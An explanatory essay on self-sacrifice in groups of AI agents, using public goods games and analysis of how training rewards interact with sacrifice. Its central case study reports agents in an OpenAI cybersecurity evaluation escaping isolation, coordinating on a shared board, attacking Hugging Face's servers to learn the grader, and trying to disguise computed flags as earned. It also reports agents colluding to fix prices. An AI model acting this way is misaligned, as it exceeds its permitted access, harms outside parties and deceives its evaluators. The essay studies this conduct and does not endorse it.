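# Self-sacrifice in groups of AI agents: can it last when their deployers compete?

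## The question and its terms

An AI agent is one running instance of an AI model, with a task, some tools (such as a command line or a web browser) and a context, which is the text it has read and written so far. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, and in some of these groups agents have given up part of their own success so that others could do better. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes how some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026 gave up their own task scores to test techniques for the other agents.

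Whether such behaviour can last depends on incentives. An agent that sacrifices for its group scores lower than one that leaves the sacrifice to others, so anything that favours high scorers works against self-sacrifice. But groups also compete. Firms that sell similar products, or users who draw on the same scarce resource, set their agents against each other, and a group whose members help one another may beat one whose members do not.

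### Groups of agents and their deployers

Many groups have a lead agent, or orchestrator, that splits a job into parts and starts subagents to do them. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a research assistant whose lead agent runs on Claude Opus 4 and whose subagents search in parallel on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Other groups have no leader. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, gave them identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and let them coordinate on a shared forum. Groups can be much larger. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

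Agents that run on the same model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) are copies of one another. They differ only in their context and scaffolding (the software around the model), and copies in similar situations tend to do the same thing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave a new branch of their code project the same name.

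Developers do not plan every group of agents. Most of OpenAI's agents should work in isolation during training and testing, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For some tasks, the company turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then talk to each other.

The deployer is the company or person who runs a group of agents and gains from its results. The deployer can also be the model's developer, as in OpenAI's tests, but usually a deployer rents a model that many others rent too, so copies of one model may work for rivals. A deployer can also be a single user with a single assistant. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many assistants that share an online service with a limit on traffic. Each can send as many requests as its user would like,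 or send fewer to keep the service fast for everyone.

Much of what agents do in groups comes from reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make behavior that led to a high reward more likely. Deployed agents do not normally learn this way; their weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again.

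### A public goods game with five agents

The traffic example is a social dilemma, where each member gains by not contributing, yet all do better if all contribute. The textbook two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* with two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does. But if both testify, they serve two years each, instead of the one year each they would have served if both had stayed silent.

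For larger groups, economists use the public goods game. Suppose five agents work for one deployer, and each can spend effort on something all five can use, such as a tested piece of code. Each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor's score (c = 1) and produces a benefit of 3 points (b = 3), which the five split equally, so every member, including the contributor, gets 3/5 = 0.6 points. A free rider is a member that takes the benefits without contributing. With k contributors in the group, a contributor ends up with 0.6k − 1 points and a free rider with 0.6k.

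| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all contribute, each gets 2. If nobody does, each gets 0. If four contribute and one free rides, the free rider gets 2.4 and each contributor gets 1.4. Whatever the others do, an agent that switches from free riding to contributing gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, so it loses 0.4. The other four gain 2.4 between them, so the group's total rises by 2.

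In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) identify two motives for defecting, greed and fear. They call a game a dilemma if it has at least one of these motives and mutual cooperation is better than both mutual defection and being exploited. The five-agent game has both motives. A lone free rider gets 2.4, more than the 2 each agent gets under full cooperation (greed), and a lone contributor gets −0.4, less than the 0 each agent gets when nobody contributes (fear).

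The dilemma depends on group size. It exists when a contribution's total benefit to the group, b, exceeds its cost to the contributor, c, but the contributor's own share of that benefit is less than c (b/n < c < b, for n members). In the experiments of *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten language-model agents played with a multiplier of three, so an agent got back 0.3 for each token it contributed, less than the 0.6 above. In a group of two, the same multiplier makes contributing profitable. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) work through this case in *Social semantics*, a paper on the vocabulary of evolutionary biology. Each contribution returns 1.5 to each member, so the contributor gains 0.5 even if its partner contributes nothing. A deployer who splits a large group into pairs could therefore get the same contributions without any agent sacrificing anything.

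### What counts as sacrifice

A sacrifice is an act that lowers the agent's own expected score and raises the expected total of its group. Contributing in the five-agent game is a sacrifice because it lowers the agent's score by 0.4 and raises the group's total by 2. The definition uses expected scores because agents act under uncertainty. A gamble with good odds that happens to fail is therefore not a sacrifice, and neither is an act that lowers the agent's score but helps nobody.

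Sacrifice is measured against what the same agent would otherwise have earned, not against what its groupmates earn. In the group of two, a contributor with an idle partner gains 0.5 while the partner gains 1.5. The contributor falls behind its partner but is better off than if it had done nothing. Researchers who study group selection call this weak altruism, and reserve "strong altruism" for acts that leave the actor worse off than if it had not acted; *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains both terms. Only strong altruism is sacrifice. Weak altruism is a case of what West and colleagues call mutual benefit, behaviour that benefits both actor and recipient. It needs no special explanation, since a purely self-interested agent would do it too.

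Help that the other side repays is also mutual benefit, spread over time. Reciprocity means answering a partner's earlier cooperation or defection in kind, and biologists long called it "reciprocal altruism". West and colleagues think the name is a mistake, because they count gains and losses over a whole lifetime, and by that measure the helper comes out ahead. For an agent, the nearest thing to a lifetime is its run, from when it starts work until its deployer shuts it down. If it shares a file in the first hour and gets a more useful one back in the third, it has made a trade. If the run ends before anyone can repay it, helping has left it worse off.

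An agent makes a sacrifice only if it had a task of its own and could have stuck to it, so obeying an order is not sacrifice. When an orchestrator tells a subagent to try a risky method so that the others can avoid it, the subagent does its task well by trying the method, and the loss falls on whoever gave the order. The distinction is less clear when a prompt encourages generosity without commanding it. An experiment that uses such a prompt partly measures how well the model follows hints.

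An agent stuck on a task it cannot solve has an expected score near zero, so it gives up almost nothing by working for the others. In the terms of the game, its cost c is 0 and each contribution earns it 0.6. To show that an agent made a sacrifice, one therefore has to show that it still had a real chance at its own task.

Cassel and colleagues built a setting that comes close to meeting all these conditions. An agent sends computing jobs to a shared queue that has just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then arrives and can make no progress unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. The researchers counted how many jobs the first agent gave up. Grok 4.3 gave way most readily, followed by GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro further behind. The gap between top and bottom was 17 percentage points. The first agent does lose something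 by giving way, but it is less clear that the total rises. Giving up a slot is a sacrifice only if the slot is worth more to the newcomer than to the agent that gives it up; otherwise it is generosity. Across the researchers' other settings, Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for other agents when it had less to lose by helping, so it is important to check how much an agent gave up before calling its help a sacrifice.

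The definition leaves out motives. A reader commenting on the online essay *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* points out that "altruistic" and "self-interested" depend on what counts as the agent's self. If a model treats the whole swarm as itself, giving up one instance's score for the swarm is hardly altruism. Counting each running instance's score allows measurement to start without settling this question.

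### Score, training reward and spread

An agent can lose three things by sacrificing itself, and losing one does not always mean losing the others. The first is its score, which is what it earns on its own task, such as answering an exam question or fixing a bug. The second is training reward, the number that the learning algorithm uses to change the model's weights. The third is the model's spread, or how widely deployers use it.

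Score and training reward differ in two common situations. During a test, developers record the score but do not train on it, so an agent that gives up score does not change the model. During training, developers sometimes use a group reward, computed from the combined results of several agents. An agent that gives up 0.4 of its own score to raise the group's total by 2 then receives more reward, so training under this rule teaches the model to give up score.

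How widely a behaviour spreads depends on people's choices as well as on training. In its "behavioral selection model", Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treats a pattern of behaviour as selected if it ends up with influence through deployment. Reward during training is one way for that to happen. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a hypothetical AI that aims at being selected by any means, "whether or not this involves giving up reward". Selection and reward can also diverge when no AI has that aim. Suppose a deployer looks only at the finished product of five agents. A model whose agents all contribute delivers 10, and a model with one free rider in every five delivers 8. The deployer renews the contract for the first model, even though its best agent scored 2 and the other model's best scored 2.4.

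Help that lowers an agent's score but earns training reward or wins customers is fairly easy to explain. An act that reduces the agent's score, reward and spread all at once is harder. Such an act can still appear, for instance because training for teamwork on one kind of task carries over to another, but every later round of training or selection pushes against it.

### What it means for sacrifice to last

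Sacrifice is internally stable if it does not collapse when free riders appear in the group. Nothing in the five-agent game ensures this. The free rider gets 2.4 and each contributor gets 1.4, so if members imitate whoever does best, contributions fall. Agents cannot rewrite their weights during a run, but they can read each other's messages and change what they do.

Biologists distinguish two forces. Within-group selection comes from differences in success among members of one group, and it favours the free rider. Between-group selection comes from differences in success among whole groups, and it favours the group that makes 10 over the one that makes 8. The balance depends partly on relatedness, which is how much more likely than chance the receiver of help is to carry the same trait as the giver. If contributors mostly meet other contributors, the benefits stay among them. Relatedness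 seems to be highest in a group of copies.

Competition between deployers could sustain self-sacrifice or erode it. It favors sacrifice if the better-performing group wins its deployer more customers and the deployer then runs more agents of the same kind. It erodes sacrifice if deployers score agents individually and keep the top scorers, because free riders score highest in a group that also contains self-sacrificing agents.

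Stability under selection means that sacrifice survives further training and deployers' choices between models. Willis and colleagues simulated a form of selection unfavourable to sacrifice. They had three language models write strategies for repeated social dilemmas, including a public goods game, under instructions to be either collective or selfish, and gave each of 512 simulated users a model and an attitude. After every round of play, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude the more the peer had earned. They ran this with groups of 4 and of 64 players. In the larger groups, the selfish attitude came to dominate and total payoffs settled at a low level. Users saw only what individual assistants earned, and no group succeeded or failed as a whole, so the simulation tests only selection by individual success.

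Sacrifice may also depend on circumstances that selection has not acted on. It is stable across settings if it persists with new partners, tasks and rivals, but one result suggests how fragile it can be. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a simulated lake voted on a rule that might remove the voter. With the same lake and rule, they volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time when the prompt ended with one sentence and 2.5% of the time when it ended with another.

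Self-sacrifice can be stable in any of these senses without being desirable. Some safety schemes use one model to check another, and they fail if the checker protects the agent it should be checking, perhaps to its own detriment. Among people, willingness to sacrifice for one's own group can accompany hostility to other groups, a combination known as parochial altruism, and a deployer's rivals would have little reason to welcome it in machines. Even peaceful cooperation can harm outsiders. Anthropic's researchers had three to eight agents compete to sell the same goods, each trying to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, and buyers lost the benefit of competition.

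## What counts as sacrifice: the OpenAI agents of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a good test of the definition of sacrifice. Each had its own task and score, and some risked both to get information for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts (including the agents' written reasoning) and a copy of the messages they exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

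### An evaluation with unsolvable tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a flag, data that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 got around the controls that separated them and began to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly in the hope of learning how the grader for their tasks worked. Of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

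According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, because the program cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. So most of the agents on the board were stuck.

Within hours the agents worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, but they did not think this would be enough to pass. They concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would also read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had got its flag without breaking in. They called an agent that had already seen its computed flag "poisoned", because they expected the grader to disqualify it for this whatever it did afterwards. In fact, OpenAI's version of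 the grader checked only the flag, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had.

### Experiments that endangered the agent's own task

Instead of submitting, agents spent days looking for a way to make a computed flag look as if they had obtained it legitimately. Some of the tests they wanted could crash or end the run of the agent that carried them out. Others required shutting down the program the agent was supposed to break into, with no way to restore it. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments".

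The board found volunteers fairly systematically. A coordinating agent called PHASEONE[big] (the bracket replaces a detail that OpenAI redacted) appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left, meaning they could do little more work before their runs ended. One volunteer, 53927, had little budget left when another agent urged it to try something that might crash it for good. It agreed and said it would report back but never did, and its transcript stops right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes other agents grew worried and then warned everyone not to repeat the test. The group learned what to avoid, and 53927 lost the rest of its run, in which it probably could not have done much.

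In another kind of experiment, some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted their answers, when they would no longer be running. If the arrangement malfunctioned, it could disturb the grading and make the agent fail. One agent noted that it would never see the result, and that helping its peers in this way would be altruistic. The word "altruistic" may not be its own, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim and they had to paraphrase this one. They do quote another agent's reasoning about the same kind of experiment: "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

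In one respect these two cases are purer examples of self-sacrifice than contributing to the public goods game with five agents, where a contributor gets back 0.6 of every point it puts in. An agent whose help arrives after its run has ended gets nothing back, so even a tiny sacrifice is a net loss. But the sacrifice may well have been tiny. An agent about to submit accepted only some risk that the extra step would spoil its submission, rather than giving up days of further work. If it already expected to fail, that risk hardly mattered to it, and Wijk and colleagues do not say whether either agent was poisoned.

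Agent 49903, which first proposed these after-the-run reports, cancelled its own minutes before submitting. It put the probability that the computed flag was right above 90%. It estimated that the report it had planned would help only in the remaining cases, which it put at under 5%, and had a more than 20% chance of spoiling its submission. Wijk and colleagues interpret this as an agent weighing the value of its discovery to the group against the risk to its own task. The figures in its reasoning also fit a simpler account, in which 49903 compared only its own chances of passing with and without the report.

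EARLY[big] had more to give up than most volunteers, because it still had a very large budget when other agents recruited it. It was already poisoned, but it asked itself whether ending its run for the team "forfeits our chance". The others pressed it with a message that included the words "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found this exchange late in their work and could not establish how the experiment went. OpenAI redacted the size of the budget, so readers cannot tell how much time EARLY[big] was prepared to give up.

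KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably make it fail its task. Its first reason was deference to the group ("We should obey collective"). Then it tried to delay the test by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, urged it to keep its promise, saying that KAM1196A, as a poisoned agent, had no score to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". KAM1196A hesitated again. It wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, "Yet continuity and fairness says go". It also noted that its own prospects were poor and that the result would be valuable to many others, and it decided to keep its word. It is unclear whether it did, because the AI model that analysed the transcript for the investigators did not make clear whether it had checked this.

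The claim that KAM1196A had no score to lose may be wrong. On 11 July it made a technical discovery that, in the investigators' paraphrase, it thought might let it pass after all. Wijk and colleagues do not date its exchange with ARVO36861B, so the discovery may have come before or after. If it came before, KAM1196A was being asked to give up a chance of passing.

In another case, the agent authorising an experiment told the volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer believed it was poisoned and saw no way to fix its own situation. It took this as a reason to help, and ran the test.

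### Whether the agents had anything left to lose

Perhaps these agents sacrificed nothing. An agent with no chance of solving its own task gives up nothing by helping others, and most of the tasks on the board had never been solved by any model. Many agents also thought the grader would disqualify them, and the recruiters looked for agents that had almost run out of time. ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, and EARLY[big] reasoned the same way about itself.

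Agreeing to an experiment lowers an agent's chance of passing by p − q, where p is its chance if it refuses and q is its chance if it agrees. Even for an agent with an impossible task, p can be above zero. Hundreds of agents were looking for a way to make poisoned agents pass, and an agent with plenty of budget could wait for them to find it. It could even free ride by letting another agent run the dangerous test and then using the result. This option is more valuable the longer an agent can wait. The case that an agent made a sacrifice is therefore stronger for EARLY[big] than for 53927, although both may have thought their own tasks hopeless.

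An agent could give up very little and still meet the definition of sacrifice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that EARLY[big] gave itself a 5% chance of being rescued in this way and thought its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By ending its run, it would give up 0.05 of an expected pass and add 3 expected passes to the others' total, a ratio of 1 to 60. In the five-agent game, a contributor gives up 0.4 points to raise the total by 2, a ratio of 1 to 5. EARLY[big]'s behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of what an agent does when helping requires it to give up as much as in the game.

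The numbers are very different if one uses the real grader instead of the one the agents imagined. A poisoned agent that already had its flag could still have submitted it and almost certainly passed, so it gave up that pass by ending its run without submitting. ARVO36861B seems to have asked KAM1196A to finish with a deliberately wrong answer instead of the computed one, although the message is cryptic and the investigators are not sure they pieced it together correctly. The group gained nothing, because the check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist. OpenAI concluded that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

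Given what the agents believed, the volunteers gave up little for a large expected benefit, but some of them may in fact have given up a lot for no benefit. That would lower the group's total and so would not count as sacrifice. Beliefs are the better guide to what an agent is disposed to do, since it can act only on what it knows. But anyone comparing the agents' results afterwards would see only that agents in the habit of helping had scored worse. In any case, the volunteers lost score, not training reward, because this was a test.

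A second difficulty is that KAM1196A spoke of obeying, and carrying out an order is not sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have taken the assignments on the board as instructions. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to such training. OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. Still, no agent on the board had authority over another or any means of punishing it. A few stayed out of things they disapproved of, including one that recognised the Hugging Face attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. KAM1196A could have kept its budget and considered doing so. Its decision looks like something between following an instruction and making a choice.

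### Why agents joined the attack

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, largely accepts the agents' expressions of goodwill as sincere. He writes that they were often "motivated purely to help peers", though he also sees some recruitment and peer pressure. He compares them to agents that follow functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were choosing for every agent that reasons as it does.

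The only published figures on motive suggest that the agents' reasons were more mixed. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. They had AI models read the agents' transcripts and tag the reasons each agent gave, which could be more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
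|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the collective, reciprocity | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, between three and four per agent. When the analysing model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose information about the scorer for about 60%, solutions or records for about 30%, and everything else, including help for peers, for about 10%. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a few errors could not explain the gap between 97 and 21.

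Information about the scorer would have helped every agent on the board, including the one that found it. An agent that went looking for it expected to benefit too, so its contribution may have been mutual benefit and not sacrifice. The two can also mix, as in a passage of reasoning that OpenAI published. An agent considered doing some research for another and noted that "our task doesn't benefit", but added that if the help freed someone's time, the collective might find a generally useful method. Such a method would have helped the first agent too.

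The table therefore provides little evidence for or against sacrifice. It covers the reasons for joining an attack that took each agent some effort, not the reasons for ending a run. Some of the riskiest experiments took place two days earlier. The table also groups the 21 agents tagged for helping peers with reciprocity, which is trade.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to free-ride. A selfish agent could have worked only on its own task and urged the others to do the general research, or tried to get them to work on its task. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own task, and a small fraction stuck to their own task, but most joined whatever project was under way, often without asking whether it would benefit them. Explicit bargains were rare, but in one case an agent offered to run a background process for another if the other did the same for it.

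This is notable because one would expect free riders in a group with 1,200 members and no means of punishment, but the evidence for it is thin. The investigators ran twelve systematic searches over the transcripts, for behaviours such as helping peers and deceiving humans, but none for free riding. They did not closely examine agents' final submissions either, so they could have missed an agent that quietly handed in others' work. Most contributions also required little sacrifice. An agent keeps the information it shares, and posting a finding takes one message. An agent with a large budget and an impossible task had little else to do with its time, and one such agent cited its large budget as a reason it could do research for others.

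### No published rate of sacrifice

Wijk and colleagues published no rate of sacrifice. They write that "a number of" agents volunteered for experiments that put them at risk, and that they found many examples of agents helping without clear benefit to their own task. A rate would require a count of the experiments and, for every volunteer, an estimate of its chances if it had refused. The after-the-run reports lack even a count. An automatic search of the board found 351 possible reports, but the investigators expect that most are false positives, because agents often triggered their own reports by accident.

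The losses are hard to count as well. On the evening of 9 July an agent warned others to stop a risky test because the volunteers had all fallen silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. The next highest number for any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours was four. This is consistent with the seven having disabled themselves, but the investigators did not have a chance to confirm it. Three days later a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Nobody knows whether those agents would have benefited from what the volunteers had found.

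The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the incident. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators caught the model in a number of errors and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This bias matters for a study of altruism, because a summary that takes the agent's side is likely to present a reckless or pointless act as generous. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have.

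OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the redactions cover the agents' budgets, which makes it harder to judge what each volunteer gave up. They also limit how far a reader can check the agents' motives, since the public version has thirty verbatim passages of reasoning and the private version had over 100.

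Finally, all of this evidence comes from one set of related events. The investigation covered little beyond a single week and a single benchmark, and the investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model. A direct test would give that model a task it could solve, set up so that helping others would leave it worse off, and see whether it helped. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to research, so neither outsiders nor its own researchers can run that test.

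## How training can teach an agent to pay for its group

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each agent for its own score, which works against sacrifice even when all the agents in a group are copies of one another. Group reward, which pools the results of several agents, can reverse this. OpenAI has not published how it rewarded the model behind most of the July 2026 incident, and other kinds of training might have produced the same behaviour.

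### Why reward for one's own score discourages helping

Developers mostly train language models with policy gradient methods. After an attempt at a task, the algorithm shifts the model's weights in the direction (G − B) ∇log π(a), a formula from *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026). π(a) is the probability the model gave to an action it took, and ∇log π(a) is the change in weights that makes this action more likely. G is the reward that followed, and B is a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. The action becomes more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

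In the five-agent public goods game, played by copies of one model, four agents contribute and get 1.4 each, while the fifth free rides and gets 2.4. The baseline is the average, 1.6, so the contributors' runs are 0.2 below it and the free rider's is 0.8 above it. The update makes all five agents less likely to contribute and more likely to free ride, because they share weights.

An agent gets no reward when the agents it helped succeed. If one agent spends its time testing a tool and another uses the result to solve its task, the algorithm marks down the first agent's run and marks up the second's. So training reinforces what the second agent did, such as reading other agents' notes.

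This is a loss for everyone, including the developer. If each copy contributes with probability x, each has an expected score of 2x, so raising x by 0.1 would raise that score by 0.2. The algorithm still lowers x because it compares an agent's score from contributing with its score from free riding while the other four stay as they are, and contributing scores 0.4 less. The update from the agent's own run leaves out the effect of its choice on the other four.

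Natural selection favors a gene according to how many copies survive, whichever animals carry them. A gene that makes an animal die to save four siblings, each with an even chance of carrying the gene, saves two copies on average for the one it loses, so it spreads. Own-score training, however, rewards each run only for what that run earned, even if the helper and the agents it helps are identical.

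The choice of baseline can change the result. If the algorithm pools a group in which all five contribute (2 points each) with a group in which nobody does (0 each), the baseline is 1 and every contributor scores above it. This requires contributors to be grouped with other contributors (high relatedness), whereas copies that decide independently end up in mixed groups.

According to Altmann and colleagues, agents that learn independently in social dilemmas often end up in mutual defection. Better baselines make learning steadier but do not prevent this, because each agent still maximises its own return. A model could also learn to think about reward directly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that instances of such a model generally share no goal, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions.

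### How much group reward it takes

The simplest remedy is to mix individual and group rewards. OpenAI did this when it trained OpenAI Five, its system for the team video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit", between 0 and 1, determined how much each of the five players was rewarded for the team's average result rather than its own.

In the public goods game, let t be the weight on the group's average score and 1 − t the weight on the agent's own. Contributing changes the agent's own score by b/n − c and the group's average by (b − c)/n. It raises the agent's reward if

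(1 − t)(b/n − c) + t(b − c)/n > 0,

which simplifies to

t > (nc − b) / (c(n − 1)).

For the five agents, with b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. At that weight, the agent's own loss of 0.4 and the group's average gain of 0.4 cancel out.

Whether the threshold rises or falls with group size depends on the kind of benefit. If the group divides up a fixed benefit, such as computing time, each member's share shrinks as the group grows. If every member can use the benefit without using it up, as with a tested piece of code, each member's benefit stays the same and the total grows with the group.

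| Agents in the group | Threshold if the total benefit stays at 3 | Threshold if each member's benefit stays at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none (contributing always pays) | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.40 |

In large groups, then, a moderate group reward is enough to make agents sacrifice for shared information, which is what the July 2026 agents were sharing. If the group has to divide what it gains, agents rarely make sacrifices for it unless the group reward is full or nearly full.

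Often agents have no points to pool and simply pass or fail their own tasks. Suppose the training reward is the number of agents in the group that pass. A sacrifice then raises the expected reward if the others' total gain in their chances of passing exceeds the agent's own loss. Say each of five agents has a 60% chance, so the expected number of passes is 3. One agent spends half its budget exploring the test environment for the others, and its own chance falls to 30%. If the other four each rise to 70%, the expected number of passes rises to 3.1. If they rise only to 65%, it falls to 2.9. An agent trained only on its own score would refuse to make the sacrifice in either case.

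The same rule leads to extreme sacrifices in a big group. With 1,200 agents, giving up a guaranteed pass is worthwhile if it raises every other agent's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, since those 1,199 gains add up to about 1.2 extra passes on average. An agent that had learned this rule would give up a task it could solve for even a small finding that it expected to reach everyone.

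### Who gets the credit

With full group reward (t = 1), all members receive the same reward. When four contribute and one rides free, each of the five gets 1.6, so the update makes both the free rider's idling and the others' work more likely if the group beat its baseline, and less likely if it did not. Over many groups these errors average out, because groups with more contributors get higher rewards, but this can take a long time. Working out which member's actions caused the group's result is called the credit assignment problem.

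One agent's effect on the total is harder for training to detect in a larger group. If every agent contributes half the time, one agent's choice in the five-agent game changes the total by 2 points, and the other four agents' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of 2. With 100 agents and the same costs and benefits, one choice still changes the total by 2 points, but the other 99 agents' choices produce a standard deviation of about 10. By this rough calculation, training needs about 25 times as many groups to detect the same effect.

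The credit assignment problem can also bring back free riding under shared reward. A contribution raises the group average, and so the contributor's reward, by (b − c)/n, which is 0.4 with five agents and 0.02 with 100. If contributing also brings an individual penalty larger than that, such as one for long transcripts, the agent earns more reward by idling.

One solution is to reward each agent for the difference it made to the group's total. With four contributors the total is 8, and if any one of them were removed it would be 6, so each contributor earns 2 and the free rider earns 0. The reward for a sacrifice then equals its benefit to the group. But this requires estimating what would have happened without each agent, which takes a lot of compute if a run lasts for hours.

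Developers of language models have dealt with the problem in different ways. PARL, the method used to train the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, trains only the orchestrator and freezes the subagents, because its developers considered credit among subagents too ambiguous and training them too unstable. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compares this with several other approaches. Some estimate each agent's contribution, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's reward. Two further methods, WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO, appear to train subagents on the outcome of the orchestrator's task. PARL could not teach subagents to sacrifice, because a frozen subagent learns nothing from the group's success. Training on the orchestrator's outcome could teach them to do whatever serves the orchestrator, however much this harms their own part of the job.

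Training agents on the team's reward alone sometimes works well enough. Zarov and colleagues cite experiments in the video game StarCraft in which agents trained this way, with shared weights, did as well as agents trained with methods designed to assign credit to each agent.

### Small teams beat one big one

The clearest experiments on how widely to share reward use simple learning agents in a game called Cleanup. Six agents live between a polluted river and an orchard. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and cleaning earns nothing. Cleaning is therefore a sacrifice whenever the cleaner could have been picking apples.

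In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) varied which agents shared rewards. Agents that kept their own rewards left most of the cleaning to a single agent and earned little. When all six shared equally, usually four cleaned and two picked. Two teams of three and three teams of two both did better, with two cleaners and four pickers. With three teams, one team often free-rode on the cleaning of the other two. Earlier studies, including one by Wang and others in 2019 on evolving altruistic motives, had found the highest rewards when the whole group shared.

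Full sharing thus produced too much sacrifice: four agents gave up apples when two would have been enough. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023), the same researchers gave each agent three weights that add up to 1: one on its own reward, one on its team's and one on everybody's. With weights of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on everybody's, agents earned 305.5 points per episode, 33% more than the 230.3 earned with full sharing. Under full sharing, the four cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they had little reason to start picking, so the group stayed stuck with too many cleaners. The researchers suspect that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share a reward.

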